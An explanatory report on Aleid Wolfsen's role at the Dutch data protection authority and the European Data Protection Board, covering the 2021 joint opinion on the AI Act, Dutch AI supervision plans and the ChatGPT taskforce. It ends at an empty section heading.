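# Aleid Wolfsen, the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the European Data Protection Board's work on AI

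## How the European Data Protection Board works and what Wolfsen did there

Aleid Wolfsen is a Dutch former judge and politician who chaired the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority of the Netherlands, from August 2016 to 1 August 2026. From May 2019 to June 2024 he was also one of the two Deputy Chairs of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or the Board), where the EU's data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the law they enforce. The Board's main work on artificial intelligence consists of an opinion for lawmakers on the proposed AI Act in 2021, a taskforce on national investigations of ChatGPT from 2023, and an opinion on AI models in December 2024, after Wolfsen had left the deputy post.

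According to *Mr. A. Wolfsen*, a short biography from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer), Wolfsen was a judge in Amsterdam and then vice-president of the court in Haarlem. He was a Labour member of parliament from 2002 to 2008, where his subjects included justice, and mayor of Utrecht until 2014. He sat on the AP's advisory council before he became the authority's chair.

### The law and the authorities that enforce it

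The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, which is any information relating to a person who can be identified, either directly or by combining it with other information. For example, in a letter about employers who owed money to several public bodies, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2022) treated a sole trader's business records as personal data insofar as they can be traced to a natural person.

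Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller needs a legal ground for each use, and the GDPR lists six, including consent, a contract with the person and a legal obligation. AI developers often rely on another, legitimate interest, which allows use without consent if the interest is lawful, the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the interest. The AP used to hold that a commercial interest alone could not qualify, but it acknowledged in its annual report for 2024 that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled otherwise.

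Each member state has at least one independent supervisory authority, which handles complaints, investigates controllers and can fine them. If a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case under a GDPR rule known as the one-stop shop. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it will not follow a reasoned objection, it must refer the dispute to the Board, along with the draft, the objections, a summary of the facts and the company's written observations. The Board then has one month, which it can extend by another, to adopt a decision by a two-thirds majority that binds the authorities. If it misses that deadline, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the Chair breaks a tie.

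The AP is the lead authority for Uber, whose European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In 2024 it fined the company €290 million for unlawfully sending drivers' data to the United States, the AP's highest fine ever according to DutchNews.nl's *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP*. A company with no establishment in the EU falls outside the one-stop shop, so every authority can act on its own, as was the case with ChatGPT at first. A regulation adding procedural rules for cross-border cases entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027, according to the legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert.

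### How a Board document comes about

The Board's 28 voting members are the heads of the 27 national authorities, or their representatives, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who supervises the EU's own institutions. Under the EDPB's *Rules of Procedure* (2022), a country with several authorities sends one joint representative. The authorities of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part in GDPR matters and may state a position, but they cannot vote or stand for Chair or Deputy Chair. The European Commission also attends without a vote.

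Most of the Board's work starts with a mandate from the plenary meeting. According to the EDPB's *Plenary meetings*, members use these meetings to decide on action and assign tasks to subgroups and taskforces. In urgent cases, the Chair can add a topic and ask the plenary to confirm it afterwards.

Other work starts with a request. The Commission may ask for advice on a bill. Under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, any supervisory authority, the Chair or the Commission may ask for an opinion on a matter of general application or one with effects in more than one member state. The requester has to give reasons, and the Board can decline if the request does not meet the criteria or if the Board has already issued an opinion on the same matter. Otherwise, the Board has eight weeks to issue its opinion once the file is complete, plus six more if the subject is complex. Authorities must take the opinion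 into account in their own cases, and if one declines to follow it, the matter can come back to the Board for a binding decision.

The rules set no comparable deadline for the Board's guidelines, which explain the law in general terms and can take a long time to finish. In April 2026 the members gave a "sprint team" until the summer to finish draft guidelines on anonymisation. In June the members were still divided over how to treat encryption and sent that point back for technical discussion.

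A rapporteur does the drafting, works comments into successive versions and presents the result to the plenary. The rapporteur is normally one authority, sometimes several, though the Board's secretariat can also take the role. For opinions under Article 64, the secretariat always drafts, and the Chair decides whether a rapporteur and members of a subgroup join it. Authorities volunteer to be rapporteur, though at the June 2026 plenary the Deputy Chair had to encourage them to come forward for an item involving the European Central Bank.

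A text passes from the rapporteur to the plenary through an expert subgroup, made up of staff from the authorities that sign up for it. The Board designates a coordinator for two years at a time, who must chair the subgroup neutrally. The subgroup looks for consensus. If it finds none, those present vote by show of hands, and the text goes to the plenary with a description of the dissenting positions and the alternatives. An authority therefore has its best chance to shape a text in the subgroup's meetings, which are closed to the public.

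The plenary usually receives the documents ten days ahead, with a note on the main issues. Members approve items that nobody wants to discuss in a single vote. They try to agree on the rest before voting. A simple majority means a majority of all members entitled to vote, present or not, so a text needs 15 votes out of 28 and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A text fails if the vote is tied, except in those binding disputes where the Chair breaks the tie. After adopting a text, the Board may open a public consultation, usually on guidelines. In June 2024 it decided it could also consult interested parties before drafting begins.

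The secretariat has three weeks to send round draft minutes, which the members approve at a later meeting. They also agree on a separate public version.

### Wolfsen as Deputy Chair

The Board's members elect the Chair and two Deputy Chairs from among themselves by secret ballot, for a five-year term that can be renewed once. Under the GDPR, the Chair convenes meetings, prepares the agenda and ensures that the Board performs its tasks on time. The Chair also represents the Board externally, under a mandate from the members.

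The deputies have fewer formal duties than the Chair. They help prepare the agenda and preside when the Chair cannot. After each election the Chair proposes a division of tasks, which stands unless a third of the members object. The Chair may also let a deputy sign documents. One of the deputies answers initial requests from the public for access to documents, and a deputy may refer an authority to the Board if it refuses to follow an opinion. Deputies have no second vote and no special control over drafting. They vote as heads of national authorities, like the other members. Their influence over the agenda matters to some extent, but it is hard to trace from outside.

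The Board elected Wolfsen deputy chair at its tenth plenary, on 15 May 2019. The minutes record the election in one sentence, without a vote tally (EDPB, 2019). He succeeded the Belgian Willem Debeuckelaere and joined the Bulgarian Ventsislav Karadjov as a deputy to the Austrian Chair, Andrea Jelinek, according to Agence Europe's *Dutchman Aleid Wolfsen elected Vice-President of European Data Protection Board* (2019). In a statement in Privacy Laws & Business' *GDPR one year on*, he promised to ensure that the members "take on board all opinions, and ultimately speak with one voice". His promise concerned the Board's procedure more than any position in data protection law.

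Four years later, on 25 May 2023, the members chose Anu Talus, the head of the Finnish authority, to succeed Jelinek, with 19 votes out of 27, and Irene Loizidou Nikolaidou of Cyprus to replace Karadjov, according to Agence Europe's *Ana Talus elected Chair of European Data Protection Board* (2023). Wolfsen stayed on as deputy chair, with his term due to end on 15 May 2024, as Moldova's data protection authority noted in datepersonale.md's *New chair of the European Data Protection Board elected*. At their June plenary, the members elected Zdravko Vukić, the director of the Croatian authority, to replace him. Talus thanked Wolfsen for his "commitment and contribution" in the EDPB's announcement, *Zdravko Vukić elected new Deputy Chair of the European Data Protection Board*. EFDPO's copy, *Zdravko Vukić elected new Deputy Chair of the European Data Protection Board* (2024), is dated 19 June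 2024.

He remained on the Board for another two years as head of the AP. At the plenary of 8 and 9 June 2026, his last in person, the Chair thanked him again and recalled his time as deputy.

Little of this relates to AI. His statement on taking office did not mention it, and neither did the thanks he received in 2024 and 2026, which also did not link him to any particular document. He spoke publicly about AI in June 2026, on NPO Radio 1's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, after President Donald Trump had asked the American company Anthropic to block foreign access to two of its most advanced models. Wolfsen took this as a warning about Dutch dependence on American technology companies. He said that if the American president wished, half the Dutch government would come to a standstill the next day. He was speaking as the departing chair of the AP, not on behalf of the Board.

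### Reading the minutes for one authority

The plenary minutes are the necessary starting point for learning what the AP did in the Board. The EDPB's *Final Minutes 121st meeting* (2026), which cover the last meeting Wolfsen attended in person, are fairly typical.

The attendance list uses abbreviations, and "NL SA" (Netherlands supervisory authority) means that someone from the AP attended. That person was not necessarily Wolfsen, since any authority may send a representative in place of its head. His presence in June 2026 is clear only from the farewell.

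The minutes give votes only as totals. On a common form for reporting data breaches, 26 members voted in favour and one abstained. The attendance list included all 27 national authorities and the EDPS, which makes 28 possible votes, so one member did not vote. The minutes do not identify that member or the one that abstained. A unanimous vote shows that no voting member opposed the text, but not whether a given authority actively supported it or merely accepted it.

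It is just as hard to tell who said what in debates. In the discussion of anonymisation, points are attributed to "some members" or "several members", and the person who presented the draft is called "the lead rapporteur". Before publication, the secretariat also blanked out the names of the authorities that were to represent the Board at a meeting on child safety online, and of those that volunteered to write about smart glasses. For two people appointed to an AI subgroup of the high-level group on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, it blanked out their names but left their authorities, those of Spain and the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

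The minutes do identify individual authorities when they contribute work of their own. The Spanish authority presented a report on third-party trackers in generative AI services, and the Irish one described recent court judgments. The AP appears as the author of two draft decisions on the Rubrik Group's binding corporate rules. These are internal rules under which a group of companies may send personal data out of the EU. The Board routinely adopted favourable or critical opinions on such drafts, and the minutes do not describe their content.

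The Board has two Deputy Chairs, and its minutes don't always name the one they mean. When an aviation strike disrupted a plenary in June 2025, the minutes referred only to "the Deputy Chair" who would preside on the second day (EDPB, 2025). If the same wording appears in minutes from Wolfsen's years, it could mean him or his fellow deputy, and only a second source can show which. The public may request unpublished documents under the EU's access rules, but Board discussions are confidential when they concern a specific individual or the consistency mechanism, the part of the GDPR that includes Article 64 opinions and binding decisions on disputes. The members can also make discussions of other topics confidential.

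### The evaluation of the AP and the change of chair

*Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (Zouridis, Leenes and colleagues, 2024) gives a narrow outside view of the AP's European work. It covers the authority's performance from 2018 to 2023 and was written for an independent committee that the AP itself had set up. Researchers from Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot analysed documents and held about thirty interviews. Parliament received the result in March 2025.

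In their summary, Zouridis and colleagues credit the AP with using its good position in the EU for joint investigations and for a more uniform reading of the GDPR. This praise is general and mentions neither Wolfsen nor any Board document. They also left the AI Act and the AP's coordinating tasks on AI and algorithms out of their study because they lacked time and money. They found that the AP had widened its mission from protecting personal data to protecting citizens in the digital world, that it had come to put more weight on policing than on explaining, and that its capacity lagged behind its promises. They could not establish how much it had achieved, because the AP counted complaints, fines and investigations but had no way to measure their effect.

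The state secretary for justice and security replied in July 2025 in a letter that the Tweede Kamer published as *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025). He concluded that the evaluation gave too little insight into the AP's efficiency and effectiveness to meet the statutory requirement, and disputed that the AP should have commissioned it. The letter also relays the committee's remark that European meetings take much of the chair's time, effort and expertise, which is relevant to Wolfsen's double role. The committee advised the AP to reconsider the working hours of its three board members, which together came to less than three full-time posts, and to consider adding a temporary member with a special assignment.

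Wolfsen's successor is Geert Potjewijd, whose appointment became public in May 2026, according to MLex's *Data protection lawyer Potjewijd appointed new head of Dutch data watchdog* (2026). He began a five-year term on 1 August. He came from the Amsterdam law firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, which he had joined in 1998 and where he had co-led the data protection practice for ten years, according to the firm's *Geert Potjewijd appointed chair of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP)* (2026). His clients there included TikTok, Oracle, Salesforce and Uber, which had received the AP's record fine. On the eve of his first day, the rights groups Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International asked him for more enforcement. In their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026), they argued that compliance with privacy law was poor and that European plans for deregulation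 put it under further pressure.

The Dutch site Netkwesties reported in September that Potjewijd is barred until May 2027 from taking part in consultations involving several big technology companies that he or his firm used to represent. The summary in Drimble's *Voorzitter Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens moet afzijdig blijven over ex-klanten* (2026) does not name the companies or mention Board meetings. If the restriction does cover those meetings, the AP could still vote, because an authority whose head is absent can send a representative with full voting rights.

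## The 2021 joint opinion on the proposed AI Act

The European Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The bill banned a few uses of AI, set requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" systems and imposed only some transparency duties on most other AI. The next day the Commission asked the Board and the EDPS for a joint opinion under Article 42(2) of Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for the EU's own institutions. The Commission has to consult the EDPS on any bill that affects the protection of personal data. If the bill is particularly important for people's data protection rights, the Commission may also consult the Board, and the Board and the EDPS then write a joint opinion, normally within eight weeks.

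The EDPB and EDPS issued *Joint Opinion 5/2021* on 18 June 2021. In Bird & Bird's *Data protection watchdogs call for a ban on automated facial recognition*, lawyers noted that the opinion did not bind the Commission, but they expected it to carry weight because the bodies that wrote it also enforce data protection law. The opinion also did not bind the European Parliament or the Council, which negotiate the final text of a law.

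### The bans

The EDPB and EDPS generally welcomed the bill, but they thought the Commission's proposed bans were so narrow that they might have little effect in practice. Their main example was remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their face or another physical trait. The draft banned only "real-time" identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with a list of exceptions.

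The EDPB and EDPS argued that police can identify protesters from recordings just as well as from live footage, and that the fear of being identified may keep people from attending protests. They also argued that a private security company using the same cameras poses the same threat to privacy. They predicted that there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running a system continuously under the proposal's exceptions. A camera in a station has to scan every passenger to find a few suspects, and nobody had worked out how to inform all those passengers properly.

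The joint opinion called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". The ban would cover faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voices, keystrokes and other biometric or behavioural signals. The opinion also called for a ban on large-scale remote identification online. Taken literally, the general ban would prohibit using such recognition even to search for a missing child, which the Commission's draft allowed as an exception.

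The EDPB and EDPS also called for a ban on using biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or any other ground on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination. They wanted to ban AI that infers emotions, except for specified health or research purposes. They also wanted to ban AI without proven scientific validity, giving the polygraph as an example.

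The draft banned "social scoring", the rating of people by their behaviour, only when done by or for public authorities. The EDPB and EDPS wanted the ban to cover companies too, since social media and cloud providers also hold enough data to do it. Finally, they asked for a ban on police systems that predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. In their view, having a computer determine someone's future behaviour independently of that person's free will offends human dignity.

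The recognition ban got the most attention, partly because the two bodies put it in the title of their press release, *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021).

### High-risk systems and the GDPR

Under the bill, a high-risk system had to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before it could go on sale with the EU's CE marking. Many providers, the companies that develop such systems, could do this check themselves. The EDPB and EDPS wanted an outside body to do it as a rule. They conceded that the GDPR does not require this for risky uses of data, but argued that the risks of AI were "yet to be fully understood".

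The EDPB and EDPS also saw a mismatch between the bill and the GDPR. The bill required the provider to assess a system's risks, but a provider cannot foresee every use. Under the GDPR, the controller is usually the organisation that uses the system, such as a shop that installs facial recognition. The two bodies proposed that the provider first make a general assessment and the user then make a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's procedure for risky processing, for its specific situation. If the AI Act classed a system as high-risk, authorities would presume a high risk under the GDPR too, but a system missing from the AI Act's list could still be high-risk under the GDPR.

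They wrote that the list omitted some uses of AI, such as setting insurance premiums or assessing medical treatments. They objected to a lasting exemption for systems already in use. The bill did not mention the people whom AI systems affect, which they called a "blind spot", and they asked for explicit rights and remedies.

The bill's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law, already mentioned that AI users must comply with data protection law. The EDPB and EDPS wanted this requirement in the binding text, so that nobody could read a CE mark as permission to process personal data. They also wanted an outside auditor to check GDPR compliance before a system received the mark.

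### The case for data protection authorities as AI supervisors

The bill required each member state to designate a national supervisory authority for AI. The EDPB and EDPS proposed giving this role to the data protection authorities, which already enforced the GDPR against AI systems that use personal data. The two bodies expected most systems under the new law to fall into that category. They also said the data protection authorities had "to some extent" the necessary knowledge of AI and fundamental rights. With a second regulator, a company could face two authorities that interpreted the rules differently for the same system.

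The joint opinion also argued on constitutional grounds that the AI supervisors should be independent, because the EU treaties and the Charter require independent authorities to supervise rules on personal data. The bill contained such rules, notably on facial recognition by the police, but did not require the AI supervisors to be independent. This argument is strong for policing but much weaker for AI in a lift or an industrial machine, which may involve no personal data.

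The EDPB and EDPS also questioned the independence of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a planned body of national AI supervisors. The Commission would chair it and could veto its rules of procedure, a dominant role they considered incompatible with a body free from political influence. They wanted the board to act on its own initiative and to propose changes to the list of high-risk systems.

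### The vote and the Dutch reaction

According to the minutes of the EDPB's *50th Plenary meeting* (2021), the members met remotely on 18 June, and several rapporteurs presented the draft. After a discussion, "a majority" agreed to propose data protection authorities as the national AI supervisors, which suggests that some members had doubts. The members also agreed to call for a general ban on certain uses of AI, and the minutes do not mention a majority or minority on this point. In the final vote, 27 EU members were in favour and one abstained. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway also supported the text.

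All 28 voting members attended, including the AP. The minutes do not include the names of the rapporteurs or the abstaining member. From the vote count, the AP either voted in favour or was the one member that abstained.

Wolfsen, as chair of the AP and vice-chair of the Board, defended the bans in Security Management's *Privacytoezichthouders pleiten voor verbod op gezichtsherkenning*. He called every camera with facial recognition a step closer to a surveillance society. He said the operator could see when he left home, which friends he visited and when he went to the doctor, and that possible help against crime was not worth giving up everyone's freedom. On systems that sort people into groups, he referred to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

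These remarks leave little doubt that he supported the bans, but he made them after the vote and did not say who had drafted the text. The AP's annual reports are less specific. Looking back on 2021, the AP expressed concern that organisations increasingly use algorithms to select people or sort them into groups. In its report on 2022, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) called itself the Dutch voice in the Board and said it made itself heard in Europe. Neither remark is evidence that it drafted the joint opinion.

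In guidelines on facial recognition, the Board repeated its call for a wider ban. The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom welcomed this in *Toezichthouders wijzen de weg naar een breder verbod op gezichtsherkenning* (2022).

The Dutch government disagreed with the bans. In their October 2021 reply to parliament, the *Brief van de Ministers voor Rechtsbescherming en van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021), the ministers said they shared the regulators' concerns. But they argued that fundamental rights law normally allows an intrusion if it is necessary and proportionate and no milder means would do. They said that absolute bans, such as the one on torture, are an exception, and that absolute bans here would also prevent lawful uses. They preferred specific bans on the principle of "no, unless". The proposed ban on emotion recognition did have exceptions, but the ministers rejected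 it because they found it too loosely defined.

### What the final Act kept

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table compares the main requests with the text as adopted that year.

| Request in 2021 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban automated recognition of people in public spaces | Bans real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement, with exceptions; treats most other remote identification as high-risk | Partly granted |
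| Ban biometric sorting on discriminatory grounds | Bans systems that infer race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits; gender is not among them | Partly granted |
| Ban emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere | Partly granted |
| Ban all social scoring | Covers companies too, but only if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages | Largely granted |
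| Ban predictions of individual offending | Bans them if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits | Partly granted |
| Outside assessment of high-risk systems as a rule | Requires it only for some of them | Mostly refused |
| GDPR compliance as an audited condition for the CE mark | Provider declares compliance itself | Partly granted |
| State in the binding text that data protection law applies | Does so in Article 2(7) | Granted |
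| Data protection authorities as national AI supervisors | Member states choose; stricter conditions for policing, migration and justice | Mostly refused |
| More autonomy for the AI board | A member state's representative chairs it and the Commission has no vote, but the Commission provides the secretariat | Partly granted |

The Act's bans are closer to the Dutch government's "no, unless" than to the general prohibition that the Board wanted. Lawmakers widened several of them, but kept exceptions in nearly all. They also added life and health insurance to the high-risk list. Where the Act matches the opinion's requests, the opinion may not have caused the change, because members of the European Parliament and campaign groups pressed for many of the same things.

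The AI board gained independence from the Commission but little power. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement*, it is one of three advisory bodies supporting the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act at EU level.

### Who supervises AI in the Netherlands

In the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (20 April 2026), the Dutch cabinet proposed ten market surveillance authorities, the Act's term for the bodies that check whether AI systems comply. The AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, had advised on the plan after consulting the other regulators, and the cabinet followed most of their advice.

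The cabinet's main argument for sector regulators is that companies already know them. A maker of medical devices already answers to the health inspectorate (IGJ), which understands the product and has powers over it. If a different authority checked the device's AI, two regulators would supervise it. The cabinet used the same reasoning to give AI in banking and insurance to the financial regulators, AFM and DNB, and AI in critical infrastructure to the RDI and the transport inspectorate. Two judicial officials would supervise AI in the courts.

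Other uses of AI have no obvious regulator. The cabinet proposed to give them all to the AP, because if they were divided among several bodies, each would need wider powers and new expertise. A diagram with the letter, *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026), lists biometrics, education, recruitment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and democratic processes. The AP would also supervise the Act's transparency duties and nearly all its bans, with exceptions for financial institutions. The RDI would be the central contact point and, together with the AP, would coordinate the ten authorities. The Commission is responsible for the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

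The AP would thus supervise most of the uses that raised the most concern in the joint opinion, although the Netherlands did not adopt the Board's model of a single supervisor. Even within the AP, the cabinet wants AI supervision to be independent of GDPR supervision and equal to it. One board member would be responsible for AI and would have to consent to every decision under the Act, so that AI supervision is represented in an authority whose main work is privacy. But the AP's two branches could then disagree about the same system, which the Board had hoped to avoid by using one authority.

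Members of the liberal party D66 were worried about the number of supervisors. In questions published by the Tweede Kamer, they asked the cabinet how ten authorities would apply the Act uniformly. The AFM assessed the bill in its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026). According to Drimble's *Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening uitvoerbaar, maar aanpassingen nodig voor effectief toezicht* (2026), the AFM considered the bill workable in essence but wanted changes to the division of tasks, enough capacity and better rules for sharing data. The 2024 evaluation found that capacity is also a concern for the AP.

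In April the bill still had to go to the Council of State for advice and then through both houses of parliament. The supervisors get their formal powers under the Act only once the bill becomes law, and the cabinet had accepted that this would probably be later than the Act requires. But the AP has begun to prepare organisations. Monterie (2026) reported in August, in *AP waarschuwt*, that the AP had told some of them to prepare for a test they must carry out from December 2027 before using high-risk AI.

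### The joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR

Under Article 2(7), both laws apply, but the article does not specify how they fit together in practice. The EDPB and the Commission are writing joint guidelines on this. In a later joint opinion, also under Article 42(2), the EDPB and EDPS said they expected the guidelines "later this year", meaning 2026. That opinion was on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act.

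In March an EU official said that the guidelines would not wait for those amendments and that a draft would go to public consultation in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). At a Dublin conference later reported in IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the Board, said that the guidelines would cover areas such as transparency. By then the European Parliament had approved the amendments, which delay parts of the Act, and a final version of the guidelines seemed possible by the end of the year. It is unclear whether the Board and the Commission have since published a draft.

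## The ChatGPT taskforce and the coordination of investigations

The American company OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could investigate it separately. Italy's authority, the Garante, did so in March 2023, after a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Garante cited the breach and its concerns about OpenAI's legal ground, transparency and age checks. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. On 11 April the Garante lifted the ban for the time being and ordered a series of changes.

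Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations that spring, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts. The French authority had at least five complaints. The Polish case began when the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented biographical details. Without coordination, OpenAI could have faced conflicting demands about the same product.

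The Board announced the taskforce in a two-sentence statement in April 2023, on the same day that Spain announced its inquiry, according to Gizmodo's *European Data Protection Board Launches ChatGPT Task Force*. According to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, every EU supervisory authority belonged to the taskforce, so the AP did too.

### The AP's questions to OpenAI

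On 7 June 2023 the AP announced that it had written to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Watchdog Wants to Know How ChatGPT Handles Personal Data* (2023) reports that the AP asked whether the company trained its system on the questions people typed into ChatGPT, and how it collected and used personal data from the internet. The AP gave a request for advice about a marital argument as an example of sensitive data. The letter was the first of several actions the AP planned on generative AI, which produces text or images, according to Security Management's *AP vraagt om opheldering over ChatGPT*.

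Members of the Dutch parliament asked whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on millions of documents from the website Docplayer.nl, including tax returns, CVs and citizen service numbers. The government replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het aan banden leggen van ChatGPT vanwege privacyzorgen* (Rijksoverheid, 2023) that it had no information about how ChatGPT processes data. It shared the concern and welcomed the AP's letter.

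The best evidence of the AP's link to the taskforce is *Concept-standpunt gebruik online generatieve AI Rijksoverheid* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023), a letter Wolfsen signed on 11 October 2023. In it, he told the state secretary for digital affairs that the OpenAI inquiry was under way and that the taskforce had met several times. The authorities had agreed to harmonise their actions as far as possible and to coordinate "answers and scope". He did not claim that the AP led any of this work.

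The letter also gives the AP's own view of generative AI. Developers get much of their training material by scraping, the automated copying of text and images from websites. The AP thought they were unlikely to have a legal ground for this when the material contained personal data. It added that developers did not check whether the text was true. Because a model does not explicitly link facts to people, the AP was unsure whether anyone could have their data corrected or deleted. And if a model is freely available, a correction may never reach everyone who has a copy.

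The government planned to discourage its departments from using online generative AI unless the providers met the legal requirements. Wolfsen thought this left too much room for interpretation. He advised a binding rule against such use, with an exception only if everyone involved could properly account for their GDPR compliance. He wanted the position to cover pilot projects as well, and asked why it left out local government.

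Wolfsen was still worried about chatbots when he left the AP. His farewell interview in the newspaper Reformatorisch Dagblad, reproduced in Drimble's *Vertrekkend AP-baas Aleid Wolfsen* (2026), was headlined "People throw their whole lives into chatbots and never get it back". The headline was about what users type in, which was also the subject of one of the AP's first questions to OpenAI. In the same interview, he said that Europe has the best protection of fundamental rights in the world.

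### The mandate of January 2024

By early 2024 other companies had chatbots too, and the members disagreed about whether the taskforce should deal with them. At the plenary of 16 January the rapporteur presented three options: keep the current mandate, extend it to other generative AI tools, or prepare a separate mandate for the Board's work on generative AI in general. According to the minutes (EDPB, 2024), the members voted to keep the current mandate. The taskforce had already agreed to limit its report to ChatGPT.

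Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’* apparently describes the same vote, and gives the result as 18 to 12 against an extension. The Board has only 28 voting members, so the total of 30 probably includes the positions of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The AP's vote is not public.

The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) lists the three tasks the plenary gave the taskforce. It was to exchange information about the authorities' enforcement and their contacts with OpenAI, help them coordinate their public statements, and quickly identify issues that needed a common approach. It had no power to question OpenAI or issue orders.

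### The report of May 2024

In its report, published on 24 May 2024, the taskforce divided OpenAI's processing into five stages because the legal questions differ between them. The stages are collecting training data, preparing it, training the model, handling prompts and answers, and training the model further on prompts.

OpenAI relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis for scraping. The taskforce did not rule this out, and wrote that safeguards could reduce the effect on people and so tip the balance in the company's favour. In a passage quoted in 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, it suggested "defining precise collection criteria" and excluding some types of data or sources, such as public social media profiles. It said the company should also delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training. The taskforce accepted that nobody can examine such large datasets case by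 case, but said OpenAI has to prove that its safeguards work.

This was milder than the AP's letter seven months earlier, in which the AP said that scraping was unlikely to have a legal ground. The AP may have changed its mind or accepted a compromise, or it may have seen no conflict, since the taskforce never concluded that OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

The taskforce wrote that fairness means a company may not pass its responsibility on to users. If someone types a neighbour's medical history into ChatGPT, OpenAI cannot escape its duties by pointing to a clause that makes users responsible for their input.

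The duty to inform people depends on where the data came from. For scraped data, OpenAI may be able to use a GDPR exemption for cases where informing everyone is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That exemption doesn't cover data it collects directly from its own users, so it must tell them if it trains on their prompts.

The taskforce was strictest about accuracy. A language model produces likely text, which may be biased or made up, but users tend to take its answers as fact, even about real people. The taskforce therefore wanted OpenAI to explain how unreliable the output can be. Such an explanation may make users more careful, but it does not correct false statements about people. The taskforce considered these explanations useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*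 (Varley, 2024).

The GDPR also gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data. OpenAI encouraged people to ask for erasure rather than correction, because correcting a model is technically difficult. The taskforce acknowledged that OpenAI offered ways to exercise these rights and wrote that the company had to keep improving them. An annex contains a questionnaire, which William Fry recommended to other companies as a checklist.

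These views do not bind the authorities. The Board said they were preliminary and did not prejudge any authority's own investigation, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The taskforce called them the "common denominator" of the authorities' interpretations. The report was not an Article 64 opinion, so an authority could depart from it without risking a binding decision by the Board.

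### The transfer of cases to Ireland

By the time the report came out, most of the authorities for which it was written were losing responsibility for their cases to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which had recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024 and become its lead authority. According to PPC Land, the Rome court later noted that other authorities that had opened investigations then sent their files to the DPC. The article does not name them, so it is not certain that the AP was among them. The AP has not published a decision on OpenAI.

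The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes one Dutch complaint that did go to Ireland. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data about them that it had used to train its models, the legal ground for using it, and the names of the parties it had exchanged their data with. Dissatisfied with the answer, the person complained to the AP on 4 October 2023. The AP transferred the complaint on 2 April 2024, and the DPC wrote to OpenAI in September.

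OpenAI then sent the complainant a copy of the data it held and more information about training, but the complainant still found access too difficult. The company explained that its training data has no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but could not find every passage about a person. It had not found the complainant's email address. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

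The DPC considered the dispute resolved and asked the complainant to respond if they disagreed. It received no reply and closed the case on 9 May 2025, nineteen months after the complaint. The complainant got more than OpenAI had first offered, but not a full copy of the training data about them. The DPC did not rule on whether the law required one. OpenAI's explanation matches the difficulty the AP had described in October 2023. OpenAI's promise covered only future training, which gives some support to Wolfsen's remark that people never get their data back.

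### The Italian fine

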